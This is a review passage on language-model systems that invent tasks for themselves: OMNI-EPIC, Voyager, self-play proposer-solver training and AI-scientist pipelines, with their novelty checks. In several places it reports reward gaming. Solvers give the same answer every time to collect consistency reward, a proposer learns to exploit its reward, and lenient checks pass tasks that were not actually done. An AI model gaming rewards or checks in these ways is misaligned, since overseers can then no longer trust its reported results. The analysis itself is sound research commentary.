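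Faldor and colleagues wanted the model to use old tasks as stepping stones, so the program gives it similar tasks in step 2. The separate screening in step 5 is needed because the model that proposes a task is given only a small part of the archive. Faldor and colleagues compare this to a researcher who takes an idea from a handful of papers and then searches the literature to find out whether it is new. Like a literature search, the screening can miss earlier work. If the embeddings fail to retrieve the old task that makes a new one redundant, GPT-4o never receives it.

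The standard for passing is also low, because a task has to meet only one of the five conditions in the prompt: it is novel, creative or surprising, fun to watch, not too easy, or useful to people. GPT-4o can therefore pass a close copy of an old task that it rates as useful, or a pointless task that is new.

To assess learnability, OMNI-EPIC uses a language model that looks at the lists of successes and failures and estimates what an agent could learn next, whereas OMNI calculated learning progress from an agent's success rates. In OMNI-EPIC, each task gets its own specialist agent, so no single agent has a learning curve across the archive.

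### Combining two bridges

One family of tasks shows how the loop builds on its own results. In the original bridge task, two platforms 50 metres apart were joined by a bridge with 2-metre gaps. Instead of gaps, the first task the model added had five coloured segments that rose and fell every two seconds, each slightly out of step with the one before, so the robot had to time its crossing. An agent learned both tasks.

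With these two successes among its examples, the model proposed a bridge with both features. It had six moving segments, each 3 metres long, with 1-metre gaps between them. The agent earned reward for staying on the bridge and for getting closer to the far platform. It started from the policy trained on the moving bridge and learned the new task. Having to jump between moving surfaces made the task harder, but the gaps were half as wide as in the original.

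Failures affected later tasks too. After an agent failed to cross an area full of obstacles, the model proposed a course with the same goal and fewer obstacles. Another agent failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, and the later platform tasks did not involve pushing.

### Two hundred tasks without training

Training an agent took about an hour per task on two graphics processors. To see what tasks the loop would produce over a longer run, Faldor and colleagues ran it for 200 iterations without any training and assumed that agents could learn every task. The tasks became very different from the original three and included a game of dodgeball, a search-and-rescue mission in a two-storey building, and a football match with moving opponents. Some were variations on the same task, such as fetching an object across open country, through connected rooms, or between two floors joined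 by a ramp.

The robot would probably have failed many of these tasks in training. The published prompt for proposing tasks rules out any that require grabbing, lifting or carrying, because the robot can't do these things. Yet one task in the long run required it to set and clear restaurant tables without breaking the dishes, and another required it to carry a heavy ball back to its starting point. The archive recorded such tasks as successes, so the model could build further tasks on them. The run is good evidence that the loop can keep producing varied ideas, but it left out the step that tests whether they are feasible.

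The code can also differ from the description. In one task's description, the robot had to clean up a construction site by picking up bricks, metal and planks and putting them in the right bins. In the code, an object counted as picked up once the robot touched it, and as placed once it then touched the right bin. The robot might be able to meet those conditions by pushing, so the coded task may be feasible even though the described task isn't.

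### What happened with training

Faldor and colleagues also ran the full loop, including training, five times. Of the 23 candidate tasks in the run they describe in most detail, agents learned 16 and failed to learn 6, and GPT-4o rejected only 1 as uninteresting. Most of the selection must therefore have happened when Claude proposed the tasks or when the agents tried to learn them.

Across five repetitions, agents that started from an earlier policy learned a median of 63 per cent of the tasks, compared with 37 per cent for agents that started from scratch on the same tasks. Both groups trained for two million steps per task, but the first group also benefited from the earlier policies' training.

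Other tests changed which examples the model saw when it proposed tasks. The number of tasks agents learned fell from 16 to 5 when the program chose the examples at random instead of by similarity, and to 7 when it showed only successes. Without the failures, the model kept proposing tasks much like ones that agents had already failed. These appear to be single runs, so the size of the drops matters more than the exact numbers.

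In the most dramatic result, agents learned none of the tasks produced by a prompt that asked for interesting tasks but no longer for learnable ones. This supports the idea that interestingness alone is a poor guide. But the new prompt also included a new instruction to design rich environments with many different objects and terrains, which could easily have made the tasks harder.

### Measuring variety and progress

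Faldor and colleagues compared OMNI-EPIC with two reduced versions to measure how much the archive and the request for interesting tasks contributed. One had no archive. The other kept the archive but dropped both the request for interesting tasks and GPT-4o's screening.

They measured variety by *cell coverage*. They turned every task into an embedding, reduced each embedding to two numbers, and plotted the tasks from all three versions on one map. They laid a grid over the map, with 50 divisions along each axis in the main analysis, and counted the cells that contained at least one task. If three ball-kicking tasks land in one cell and a staircase task lands in another, coverage is 2.

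In the long runs without training, OMNI-EPIC covered more cells than either reduced version. Faldor and colleagues report the differences as statistically significant, but each version had only three runs. If OMNI-EPIC and a reduced version were equally good, all three OMNI-EPIC runs would still beat all three of the other's by chance one time in 20. In the short runs with training, some of the differences were not significant, which Faldor and colleagues attribute to the length of the runs.

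Cell coverage, like novelty search, doesn't distinguish a worthwhile new task from a strange one. The full prompt's definition of "interesting" includes being novel compared with tasks the robot has learned, so when the reduced version dropped the request for interesting tasks, it also dropped an instruction to be different. The resulting fall in variety is unsurprising. The reduced version also lacked the screening, so the experiment can't show whether the screening contributed anything.

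The measure of progress, *ANNECS-OMNI*, extends an earlier one called ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. ANNECS counts a task if it was neither too easy nor too hard when the system created it and the system eventually solved it. ANNECS-OMNI adds a third condition, that a language model must label the task interesting compared with the tasks already solved. If a system creates ten tasks of suitable difficulty and solves eight, and the model labels six of those eight interesting, ANNECS is 8 and ANNECS-OMNI is 6.

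OMNI-EPIC scored significantly higher on ANNECS-OMNI than both reduced versions, over five runs each. But this measure partly tests whether one judgement by a language model agrees with another. OMNI-EPIC prompts a model for interesting tasks and discards those that a model labels uninteresting, and the measure then counts the ones that a model labels interesting. The version without these steps is at a disadvantage on the third condition whether or not a person would see any difference.

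The two measures gave identical results for OMNI-EPIC, so the third condition excluded no tasks. Faldor and colleagues take this to indicate that all the tasks it learned were interesting. The same result would occur if the model readily rated tasks as interesting, or if it gave the same answer when prompted twice with much the same question. OMNI-EPIC also beat both reduced versions on plain ANNECS, which is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a model's rating of what is interesting.

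The count kept rising throughout the runs, and Faldor and colleagues call this a new high watermark for open-ended algorithms. But a cumulative count can't fall, and the runs with training covered only about 25 tasks each, too few to show whether the system would eventually stop producing new tasks.

### What people checked

Faldor and colleagues asked 50 people to watch videos of the robot, read the task descriptions and decide whether the robot had succeeded. Their answers agreed with the automatic success check 72.7 per cent of the time. This comparison tests the success check, not the model of interestingness. The paper reports no human ratings of whether the tasks were interesting.

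Errors in the published code may explain why the agreement wasn't higher. In the combined bridge task, the robot is supposed to reach the far platform. The code requires it to come within 25 centimetres of the centre of a platform 3 metres long, probably because the model used half the platform's thickness where it should have used half its length. A robot standing near the edge would look successful to a person, but the code would count it as a failure. In another task, the robot is supposed to push a box against a wall, climb onto the box and jump from it onto the wall. The code counts any contact with the wall as success, so the robot could pass by driving up to the wall and touching its side.

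Such errors also affect problem selection, because the model builds on the tasks that the archive records as mastered. It can end up building on a skill the agent hasn't learned if the check is too lenient, or avoiding one the agent already has if the check is too strict.

### Looking for surprises in language models

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) uses the same kind of loop to find out what a language model can and can't do. One model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject". The scientist sees a random sample of archived tasks, writes a new family of tasks in Python, and adjusts the difficulty after checking how easily the subject solves them. It then retrieves the most similar archived tasks and discards the new family unless it is "interestingly new". The subject attempts each surviving task several times,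 and the archive records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a failure mode. The loop uses the tasks to test the subject, not to train it.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks that passed the filter, at about 10 cents per task. They covered logic puzzles, programming, mathematics, legal texts and creative writing. GPT-4o solved a new riddle with 17 clues. But when asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", it did not replace "dog". After 5,000 rounds, the filter still accepted about 20 per cent of new proposals.

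People judged 92.2 per cent of the tasks clear and valid. They also largely agreed with the automatic scoring of GPT-4o's answers, with an F1 score of 0.86 out of 1. F1 combines the share of scorer-accepted answers that people also accepted with the share of human-accepted answers that the scorer also accepted. Agreement was lower on tasks people considered very difficult, and the scorer was slightly too generous. As with OMNI-EPIC, the survey didn't include a question about whether the tasks were interesting.

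Lu and colleagues present one task as a surprising success, but it shows how an error can get through. The task asks GPT-4o to identify a solid from three views. The front view has a triangle 3 units high on top of a square 4 units high, 7 units in total, but the side view is only 5 units high. The views seem to contradict each other, and GPT-4o's answer describes a pyramid that is 3 units high with a total height of 5.

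When Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the scientist, inventing tasks for GPT-4o, 2,873 tasks passed the filter, more than twice as many as before. Lu and colleagues found them more abstract and interdisciplinary, with topics such as quantum-inspired biology and a language for creatures that communicate by echolocation. They suggest using several scientists to produce a wider range of tasks. However, the scientist also applies the filter, so Claude may have proposed more new tasks or may have filtered them less strictly. Using the same model to filter both sets of proposals would help to separate these explanations.

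### Changes to the screening

Later systems keep the archive but use different tests for admitting tasks. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) describes AC/DC, which develops tasks and language models together. A language-model judge compares each new task with only the three most similar ones in the archive and decides whether it is new enough, to catch trivial variants such as a mathematics problem with different numbers. The paper argues that embeddings can match two physics problems that have different stories but the same underlying principle, and that the judge can catch relationships the embeddings miss. In OMNI's experiments, embeddings confused similar wording with similar tasks, which is some reason for caution. The judge can correct that mistake only if the relevant old task is among the three it sees.

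*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses a simpler test. Its program picks a level from an archive, and a model uses the agent's results on that level to describe a new one and write its code. An agent then runs briefly in the new level to check that the code works. The generation cycle has no separate step for judging whether a level is interesting. The researchers found that the extra levels gained by repairing broken code weren't worth the computation, so they generate more levels than they need and discard the broken ones.

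*CODE-SHARP* (2026) makes the learnability test stricter. A model proposes new skills that build on those in the archive, and a second model call judges them. The program then trains a copy of the agent on the whole archive plus the candidates, and admits only the skills that the agent can learn. Later calls to the model also include the rejected proposals. OMNI-EPIC keeps no record of the tasks it rejects as uninteresting, so its model could in principle keep proposing the same kind of task.

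*CODE-SHARP* justifies its judge of interestingness by citing OMNI and OMNI-EPIC as demonstrations that language models are effective proxies for human judgement. Neither provides much support for that claim, because OMNI compared its model with labels that the researchers had written themselves, and OMNI-EPIC collected no human judgements of interestingness. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) likewise criticises both for taking their idea of interestingness from a language model without comparing it with what people select.

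## Choosing the next goal from the agent's own state

OMNI-EPIC starts from tasks in an archive, but a system can also start from the agent's current situation. For example, the obvious next step for a Minecraft player who has just found iron is different from that for a player standing in a desert. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used this idea to build an agent that explores Minecraft with no fixed goal.

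In Voyager, GPT-4 plays the game by writing short programs that call ready-made commands for mining, crafting, smelting and fighting. The agent learns without training a neural network, by storing the programs that work in a *skill library* and retrieving the most relevant ones for each new task. A separate call to GPT-4, the *automatic curriculum*, picks each task.

### From an inventory to a task

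The prompt for the curriculum gives GPT-4 the goal to "discover as many diverse things as possible". It also describes the agent's state, including its inventory and equipment, the blocks and creatures nearby, the type of terrain, the time of day, and its health and hunger. It lists the tasks the agent has completed and those that proved too hard. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5, adds questions and answers about the game, such as what one can find in a jungle.

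GPT-4 writes out its reasoning and then proposes a single task in a short phrase, such as "Craft 1 stone pickaxe". The task must be new and interesting but not too hard for the agent's current resources and skills. GPT-4 may repeat a task only when the agent needs more materials for something harder.

Wang and colleagues give a sample inventory of 4 cobblestones, 7 oak planks, 6 blocks of dirt, 4 pieces of raw iron, 1 piece of coal, a furnace, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe and a stone pickaxe. Mining more cobblestone would be repetitive. Mining a diamond is too hard because it requires an iron pickaxe. But the agent has ore, fuel and a furnace, so "Smelt 4 raw iron" would meet every condition. It would also prepare the agent to mine diamonds, since three of the ingots and two sticks cut from the planks make an iron pickaxe.

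GPT-4 then writes a program for the task and runs it in the game. Another call to GPT-4 compares the agent's final state with the task. If the inventory now holds four iron ingots, Voyager stores the program and adds the task to the completed list. If it doesn't, GPT-4 rewrites the program using a critique and any error messages. After four failed rounds, Voyager adds the task to the failed list and the curriculum proposes another task. GPT-4 can propose the failed task again later, when the agent may be better equipped.

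This check can reject a success or accept a failure. Wang and colleagues report that it sometimes didn't accept spider string as evidence that the agent had killed a spider. Its prompt also includes an example in which rotten flesh in the final inventory counts as proof that the agent killed a zombie, so an agent that was already carrying some could pass without killing one.

The check also limited which tasks GPT-4 could choose. Voyager couldn't see the screen, so the prompt excluded building, placing, planting and trading, which are hard to confirm from the agent's status alone. This ruled out much of what people enjoy in Minecraft, regardless of how interesting those tasks might have been. The agent did build a house and a portal in a separate demonstration, where people either criticised its work or broke the job into steps.

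### What the curriculum contributed

Voyager found an average of 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, over three runs. Wang and colleagues compared it with three general-purpose methods for language-model agents, which they adapted to Minecraft and instructed to explore and get as many items as possible. The best of these, AutoGPT, which breaks a goal into smaller ones, found 11, 22 and 25 items in its three runs. The other two, ReAct and Reflexion, never found more than five.

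AutoGPT lacked Voyager's curriculum, skill library and self-check, and treated a step as complete if the code ran without an error. The missing self-check alone could explain the whole gap between the two systems. When Wang and colleagues removed the self-check from Voyager, the number of items fell by 73 per cent, which would leave about 17, slightly fewer than AutoGPT's average of 19.

Replacing the curriculum tests its value more directly. When each task was instead drawn at random from 101 items that Voyager had obtained in the full experiments, the number of items obtained fell by 93 per cent, to about four. A well-prepared agent could obtain any item on the list, but many were out of reach for an agent with an empty inventory, and each failure could use up four rounds. The result shows how much attempting tasks in the wrong order slows progress. It can't show whether GPT-4 is good at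 judging which items are worth pursuing, because Voyager's own choices had already determined what was on the list.

The hand-written curriculum also did worse than GPT-4's, but it was a weak baseline. It had ten steps, from chopping wood to mining a diamond. An agent that completed all ten would have only about a dozen kinds of item, so the list was bound to do worse on variety. A long list written by an experienced player trying to collect as many different items as possible would have been a fairer comparison.

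The skill library made little difference at first and more later on. The table gives the average number of rounds each version needed to make its first tool of each material:

| Version | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run of three) |
| Voyager without the skill library | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |

Without the library, Voyager also tended to stop finding new items later in a run. In another test, each agent started in a new world with an empty inventory and had to make four specified items, such as a compass. The curriculum did not choose these goals. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with its library and in 11 without it, but it was faster with the library. AutoGPT succeeded in none of its 12 attempts, and in 4 when it was given Voyager's library.

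Choosing a good task also helps an agent little if it can't carry the task out. Voyager found less than a fifth as many items when GPT-3.5 wrote the programs instead of GPT-4, even though GPT-4 still chose the tasks.

The contribution of prior knowledge is harder to measure. Minecraft is one of the most widely discussed games on the internet, and GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of text about it. Players commonly know the order from wood to stone to iron to diamond, and the prompt itself includes advice to look for rare resources and upgrade tools with better materials. GPT-4 may have chosen tasks by recognising what was worth doing next or by recalling what players usually do. Testing Voyager in an unfamiliar game, or in a version of Minecraft with new names and recipes, could help separate these explanations, but Wang and colleagues ran no such test. GPT-4 sometimes proposed making a copper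 sword or chestplate, neither of which existed in the game. These proposals look like guesses by analogy with iron and gold, and suggest that GPT-4 relied partly on general expectations about such games.

The count of items doesn't settle the question either. A diamond counts the same as a second kind of plank. The count is a reasonable measure of how well Voyager followed the instruction to find diverse things, but people chose diversity as the goal.

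### Training the model that proposes tasks

GPT-4 chose Voyager's tasks without being trained to do so. Other systems use a form of *self-play*, in which a *proposer* writes problems and a *solver* attempts them, and train the proposer by rewarding it for problems that suit the solver. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained one language model to play both roles, using no human-written problems except one trivial starting program.

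Every task involves a short Python program, an input and an output. For example, a program that doubles a number and adds one turns an input of 3 into an output of 7. In one kind of task, the solver predicts the output from the program and the input. In another, it gets the program and an output, and finds an input that produces that output. In a third, it writes the program from several pairs of inputs and outputs.

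To propose a task of the first two kinds, the model reads some of its earlier tasks and writes a different program with an input. The system runs the program twice and accepts it if it works, gives the same output both times and avoids certain packages that could cause harm. This gives a correct answer without a human marker. The solver then attempts the task several times. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

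$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An impossible task earns nothing, and neither does one the solver always gets right. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) uses a different reward, in a method based on an earlier system called R-Zero. It measures how often the solver's attempts agree with each other, so it doesn't need a correct answer. If m is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, the reward is 1 − 2|m − ½|. With eight attempts, the two formulas give:

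| Attempts out of 8 | *Absolute Zero*, if this many are correct | *Learning What to Practice*, if this many give the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | not possible |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues describe their formula as favouring moderate difficulty, but the highest score goes to a task that the solver gets right only once. Luck softens this preference. If the solver has a true chance p of success on each attempt, the average reward over n attempts is

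$$(1-p) - (1-p)^n$$

The second term is the chance that every attempt fails, in which case the reward is zero. With eight attempts, the average reward peaks at 0.65, when p is about 0.26. A task with a 5 per cent chance of success averages 0.29, because the solver fails all eight attempts about two times in three. More attempts shift the peak towards harder tasks, and with 16 it occurs when p is about 0.17.

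The reward does not depend on what the task is about. A program that finds the shortest route between two towns and one that shuffles meaningless numbers earn the same reward if the solver succeeds equally often on both. Like learning progress, the formula does not measure whether a task is worth learning.

Unlike learning progress, it can also keep rewarding a task on which the solver has stopped improving, as with the jungle planks in Minecraft. For example, a program might scramble a number through hundreds of arithmetic steps and print the remainder after division by four. A solver that can't follow the steps would still guess correctly about one time in four. The task would pass the checks and earn close to the highest average reward, even if the solver never got better at it.

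Training still improved the model a good deal. On standard coding and mathematics problems, the average score of Zhao and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter coding model rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Among earlier models of that size trained by reinforcement learning on problems collected by people, the best scored 48.6. The method helped a Llama model less, raising its score from 16.0 to 19.2. Training on collected problems raised it to 20.5.

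The reward for proposing good tasks accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Zhao and colleagues tested the full method on a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model, and the average rose from 39.8 to 46.8. When they trained only the solver and prompted the proposer without training it, the average still reached 45.4. It reached only 43.8 when they trained the proposer but no longer showed it earlier tasks. In this experiment, showing the proposer past tasks helped more than training it to choose tasks by difficulty.

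### When the proposer runs out of new tasks

Experiments in 2026 found that the solver often gets worse or stops improving, even though the proposer can keep writing tasks indefinitely.

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, studied what happens without a check on which tasks enter training. Their model had to predict the output of Python programs it had written itself. Before training, it got about 14 per cent right. With a filter that admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, accuracy rose to between 67 and 71 per cent. Without the filter, it fell below 1 per cent under all four reward combinations they tried.

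The collapse happened in two ways. Some solvers were rewarded for matching their own other attempts. The easiest way to do that is to give the same answer every time, right or wrong, and these solvers soon received almost full reward for answers that were nearly all wrong. Other solvers were rewarded for matching the program's real output. They failed because the proposer filled the training set with programs whose output depended on chance or on details of the computer. When Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny deterministic programming language, the second kind of collapse disappeared but the first remained.

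The filter kept training stable but didn't maintain the supply of useful tasks. The solver improved quickly for about 160 steps while new problems arrived, then more slowly as it practised stored ones, and stagnated after about step 440. Late in training, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's tasks entered the training set. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that tasks match the solver's level, not to the check for working programs. Admitting some invalid programs didn't help. They suggest designing a better curriculum or periodically adding tasks from outside, which could again involve people in choosing problems.

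Loss of variety is a related problem. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that the proposer stagnates early in training, at about the time the solver stops improving, and that standard measures of diversity miss this. They may miss it because they can reward differences in wording. *Learning What to Practice* uses a repetition penalty from R-Zero that groups questions in the same batch if they share many words and phrases. A proposer could avoid the penalty by changing a problem's story but keeping the mathematics, or by repeating a question from an earlier batch. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls this problem "Diversity Illusion" and responds with a penalty that uses a memory of past questions and a measure of diversity based on the skills that questions require.

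Even varied and difficult tasks may not help the solver on other kinds of problems. *BenchEvolver* (2026) had a model write harder versions of coding problems, then trained the model on them. Training on these alone gave the best results on similar problems produced by a different model, but not on public benchmarks.

*CompassPlay* (2026) tries to reward usefulness directly, arguing that a success rate can identify tasks near the solver's ability but can't show how much practice on them would help. It compares *gradients*, the directions in which training would adjust the model's parameters. The proposer gets a higher reward when practice on its task would push the solver in the same direction as practice on a set of reference problems. This is closer to measuring a task's worth than difficulty is, but only relative to the reference problems. In the coding experiments, these were a fixed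 external set with known solutions, so whoever chose the set decided what was worth learning. Self-Guided Self-Play, a system that Pu and colleagues discuss, added a third role, a "Guide" that scores proposed problems for relevance, after the proposer learned to exploit its reward.

All these methods are hardest to apply where no program can check an answer. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) points out that difficulty is poorly defined in such fields, and that proposers tend to favour tidy, familiar tasks over rarer, more demanding ones. *J-Zero* (2026) uses a judge instead, trained alongside the proposer and solver. The proposer gets a higher reward when the judge gives the solver's answers low scores. On its own, that reward would favour a vague or unanswerable question as much as a hard one.

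## Generating, scoring and checking research ideas in AI-scientist pipelines

An *AI-scientist pipeline* generates research ideas, runs experiments on them and writes up the results, although no program can determine whether a research question was worth asking. One of the most widely discussed is The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university collaborators. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) described the first version in *The AI Scientist*. This version does research in machine learning because a computer can run all the experiments. It keeps a growing archive of ideas, a method they took from open-ended learning, citing OMNI and OMNI-EPIC among others.

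### From a template to fifty ideas

People first choose a research area and write a *template*, a small working program that trains a model and plots the results. Lu and colleagues used three templates. One trained diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, on simple two-dimensional shapes. Another trained a small language model on texts such as the works of Shakespeare. The third was used to study "grokking", in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has learned its training examples. They also supplied one or two seed ideas, such as changing the learning rate (the size of the adjustments a model makes during training).

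A language model then proposes ideas one at a time. Its prompt contains the template's code and all the ideas so far. The model explains how each new idea differs from the others, plans the experiments, and rates the idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. It can revise the idea over several rounds. Each run produced 50 new ideas.

The template restricts these ideas a good deal because the system has to test each one by editing the same small program, without new datasets. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the system independently in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They had expected it to need only a written prompt, but they spent about 15 hours writing a template for it.

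Here is one idea that Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed for the diffusion template, with the experimental plan shortened:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising for Dynamic Feature Balancing in Low-Dimensional Diffusion Models |
| Experiment | Split the network into a global and a local branch, learn how to weight them at each step, and compare the result with the original network |
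| Interestingness | 9 |
| Feasibility | 8 |
| Novelty | 8 |
| Novel | true |

The model gave the three numerical scores when it proposed the idea. The last entry, "true", came from a separate literature search.

### Scores that select nothing

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the model can overestimate how interesting, feasible or novel its ideas are. The system's automated reviewer recommended rejecting the finished paper on this idea and gave it a 5, while the average accepted conference paper gets about 6.

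The overestimates do little direct harm because the scores don't determine which ideas the system pursues. Beel and colleagues found that only the true-or-false novelty label affected what happened next. The scores might still influence later ideas, since the prompt shows the model its archive.

The first version hardly had to choose among its ideas. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the diffusion template, 49 of 51 ideas passed the novelty check, and 38 of those got through their experiments and became papers. Each paper cost 10 to 15 dollars, so it was affordable to try every idea that passed.

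The archive can also include review scores from finished papers, so that the model can learn which problems led to highly rated work. But Lu and colleagues generated the ideas without waiting for reviews, which let them run the experiments in parallel. In these runs, the outcome of one project could not affect the choice of the next. They saw no drop in the average review score. In OMNI-EPIC, by contrast, hiding past failures from the model sharply reduced the number of tasks that agents learned. Perhaps the review scores carried too little information to help, or the automated reviewer was too coarse to detect the difference.

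### Searching for earlier work

This leaves the novelty check as the only step that rejects ideas before the experiments. It works as follows:

1. The language model writes a query for Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers.
2. It reads up to ten results, including their titles and abstracts.
3. It either decides whether the idea is new or writes another query, for up to ten rounds.

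The prompt tells the model to be a harsh critic, but its rule for deciding is lenient. An idea counts as new if the model has searched enough and found no paper that significantly overlaps with it, so an old idea can pass if the search is poor.

The model that proposes an idea also checks it. Adding up the results that Lu and colleagues report for the three templates gives these totals:

| Model | Ideas passed, out of 154 | Share |
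|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 146 | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 136 | 88% |
| DeepSeek Coder | 125 | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 108 | 70% |

They warn against using these figures to compare how novel the models' ideas were. Llama may have proposed more familiar ideas than Claude, or may have judged its own ideas more strictly. The totals also appear to include the seed ideas. GPT-4o passed all 51 ideas in the grokking template, so if the seed idea was included, GPT-4o approved that too.

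The Semantic Scholar search also can't detect repetition between runs. Lu and colleagues found that different runs, and even different models, often produced very similar ideas. These ideas aren't in Semantic Scholar, so each run could approve the same one as new.

### Known techniques marked as new

Beel and colleagues tested the system on the topic of recommender systems that use less energy. They gave it two seed ideas, adapting the learning rate during training and e-fold cross-validation, which saves energy by testing a model on fewer splits of the data. They knew that neither idea was new. Using GPT-4o, the system generated ten more ideas, then marked all twelve as novel.

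The ten included two well-known techniques, hybrid matrix factorisation and micro-batching for stochastic gradient descent (the standard method of training a model on a few examples at a time).

One could defend some of these labels, since Beel and colleagues grant that some of the ideas may be new within recommender systems, and using an old technique to save energy could be a small contribution. That defence doesn't work for e-fold cross-validation, because Semantic Scholar had papers on it under exactly that name, and a search for the idea's title should have found them.

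The test covered only one template, one dataset and one field. In earlier trials, the system did sometimes label an idea as not novel. The test shows that the novelty check can fail on easy cases, but twelve ideas are too few to estimate how often.

### Looking for the sources

In a larger test, Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to examine 50 documents written by language models. Ten were papers that the developers of The AI Scientist had showcased. The other 40 were proposals from an idea generator that Chenglei Si and colleagues published in 2024, which ranks its ideas in a tournament and then checks them against the literature. Si's group had released four of these proposals as samples, and the other 36 were new.

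The experts were told to presume plagiarism and search for the source. They scored each document from 1, for a completely original idea, to 5, for a method that matched one or two earlier papers point by point. A 4 meant that a significant part of the method was a mix of two or three earlier works. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the suspected sources' authors about every document that scored 4 or 5, and adjusted the scores according to their replies.

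The reported 24 per cent is the share of documents that still had a 4 or 5 after the source authors had replied:

| Documents | Number | Confirmed at 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from The AI Scientist | 10 | 3 |
| Sample proposals from Si's group | 4 | 2 |
| New proposals | 36 | 7 |
| Total | 50 | 12 |

The method in one of Si's sample proposals matched that of a 2023 paper on measuring uncertainty in language models. The proposal used the term "resonance graph" for what the paper called a "weighted adjacency matrix". Experts in the original study had read the proposal without recognising its source, probably because they had been asked to rate it rather than look for a source.

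Another six documents scored 4 or 5, but their source authors couldn't be reached. Including all six raises the figure to 36 per cent, which is probably too high. The published table implies that source authors replied about 18 documents and lowered the score below 4 for six of those. If the same proportion of the unchecked documents kept a score of 4 or 5, four would count, and the figure would be 32 per cent.

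The estimate could be too high or too low. Experts who expect plagiarism may see it too readily, and source authors have an interest in finding that others copied their work. But the experts had limited time and may have missed some sources. The sample is also so small that, even if the 50 documents were selected at random, the plausible range would be about 14 to 37 per cent.

The study didn't include human-written proposals, so it can't show whether language models borrow more than people do. The novelty checks did miss a good deal of borrowing, since all the documents that scored a 5 had already passed one.

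### Why the check misses them

A check can fail because the search doesn't find the earlier paper, or because the model reads that paper and doesn't recognise the overlap. Gupta and Pruthi tested these separately. They had GPT-4o turn 480 published papers into disguised research proposals, and measured how often a model detected the copying:

| What the model could use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
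|---|---|---|
| The source paper itself | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| Searches of Semantic Scholar | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Its memory alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Both models usually recognised the overlap once they had the right paper, so most of the failures came from the search. A rough calculation shows how many. The chance of catching a copy is

$$P(\text{caught}) = P(\text{source found}) \times P(\text{recognised once found})$$

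If Claude recognised a source equally well in both settings, its searches found the source in about 58 per cent of cases (0.513 / 0.888). The same calculation gives 77 per cent for GPT-4o, which may have had an advantage because it wrote the disguised proposals.

Two other tools did worse. Neither Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector that matches text, nor OpenScholar, which searches 45 million papers, caught any of the 36 proposals Gupta and Pruthi gave them.

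The searches in this test lasted at most five rounds, and The AI Scientist's ten rounds might find more. But real ideas are probably harder to trace than a deliberate copy of a single paper. The literature check in Si's generator removes only about 10 in every 1,000 proposals. If 7 in 36 of the remaining proposals are close to earlier work, as in the expert study, about 190 unoriginal proposals pass the check. Even if all ten rejections were correct, the check would catch only about 5 per cent of unoriginal proposals. This is a rough estimate from small numbers, but it is far below the 51 per cent that Claude achieved on deliberate copies.

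The test also contained only copies, so it can't show how often a check wrongly rejects a new idea. A program that rejected every proposal would have scored 100 per cent. The rate of wrongful rejections matters when making checks stricter, because most good research overlaps somewhat with earlier work. Even a perfect novelty check would not measure whether an idea was worth trying.

### Searching while the idea takes shape

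Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, removed the code template. The system starts from a topic description, writes proposals that resemble grant applications, and creates its own code. It also chooses the metrics for judging its experiments, so it does part of the evaluation as well as choosing the problem.

The new version searches Semantic Scholar while it develops an idea, so the results can change the idea. The first version searched only after the idea was complete. The new prompt calls for at least one search before the idea is final, and it no longer includes an instruction to score ideas for interestingness, feasibility and novelty.

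Once the experiments begin, a language model still chooses how to investigate the idea, which is already fixed. The system tries many variations of the code, and the model picks which to develop further by looking at their performance, training curves and plots.

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes both versions. The template-free version uses newer language models and still combines idea generation with a literature search. The search could improve the ideas, but this depends on finding the right paper, which was the weak point in Gupta and Pruthi's test. The main article compares the system's automated reviewer with human decisions on a large set of conference papers, but reports no similar test of the novelty check.

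The developers acknowledge some of the problems. In the *Nature* article, Lu and colleagues list "naive or underdeveloped ideas" and inaccurate citations among the common failures, and warn that such systems could reuse other people's ideas without credit. Sakana AI repeated the points about weak ideas and citations when it announced the article. These general admissions don't address the individual cases that Beel's and Gupta's groups found.

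### People picked the three ideas

The developers tested the template-free version by submitting three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", covered negative results and unexpected failures in deep learning.

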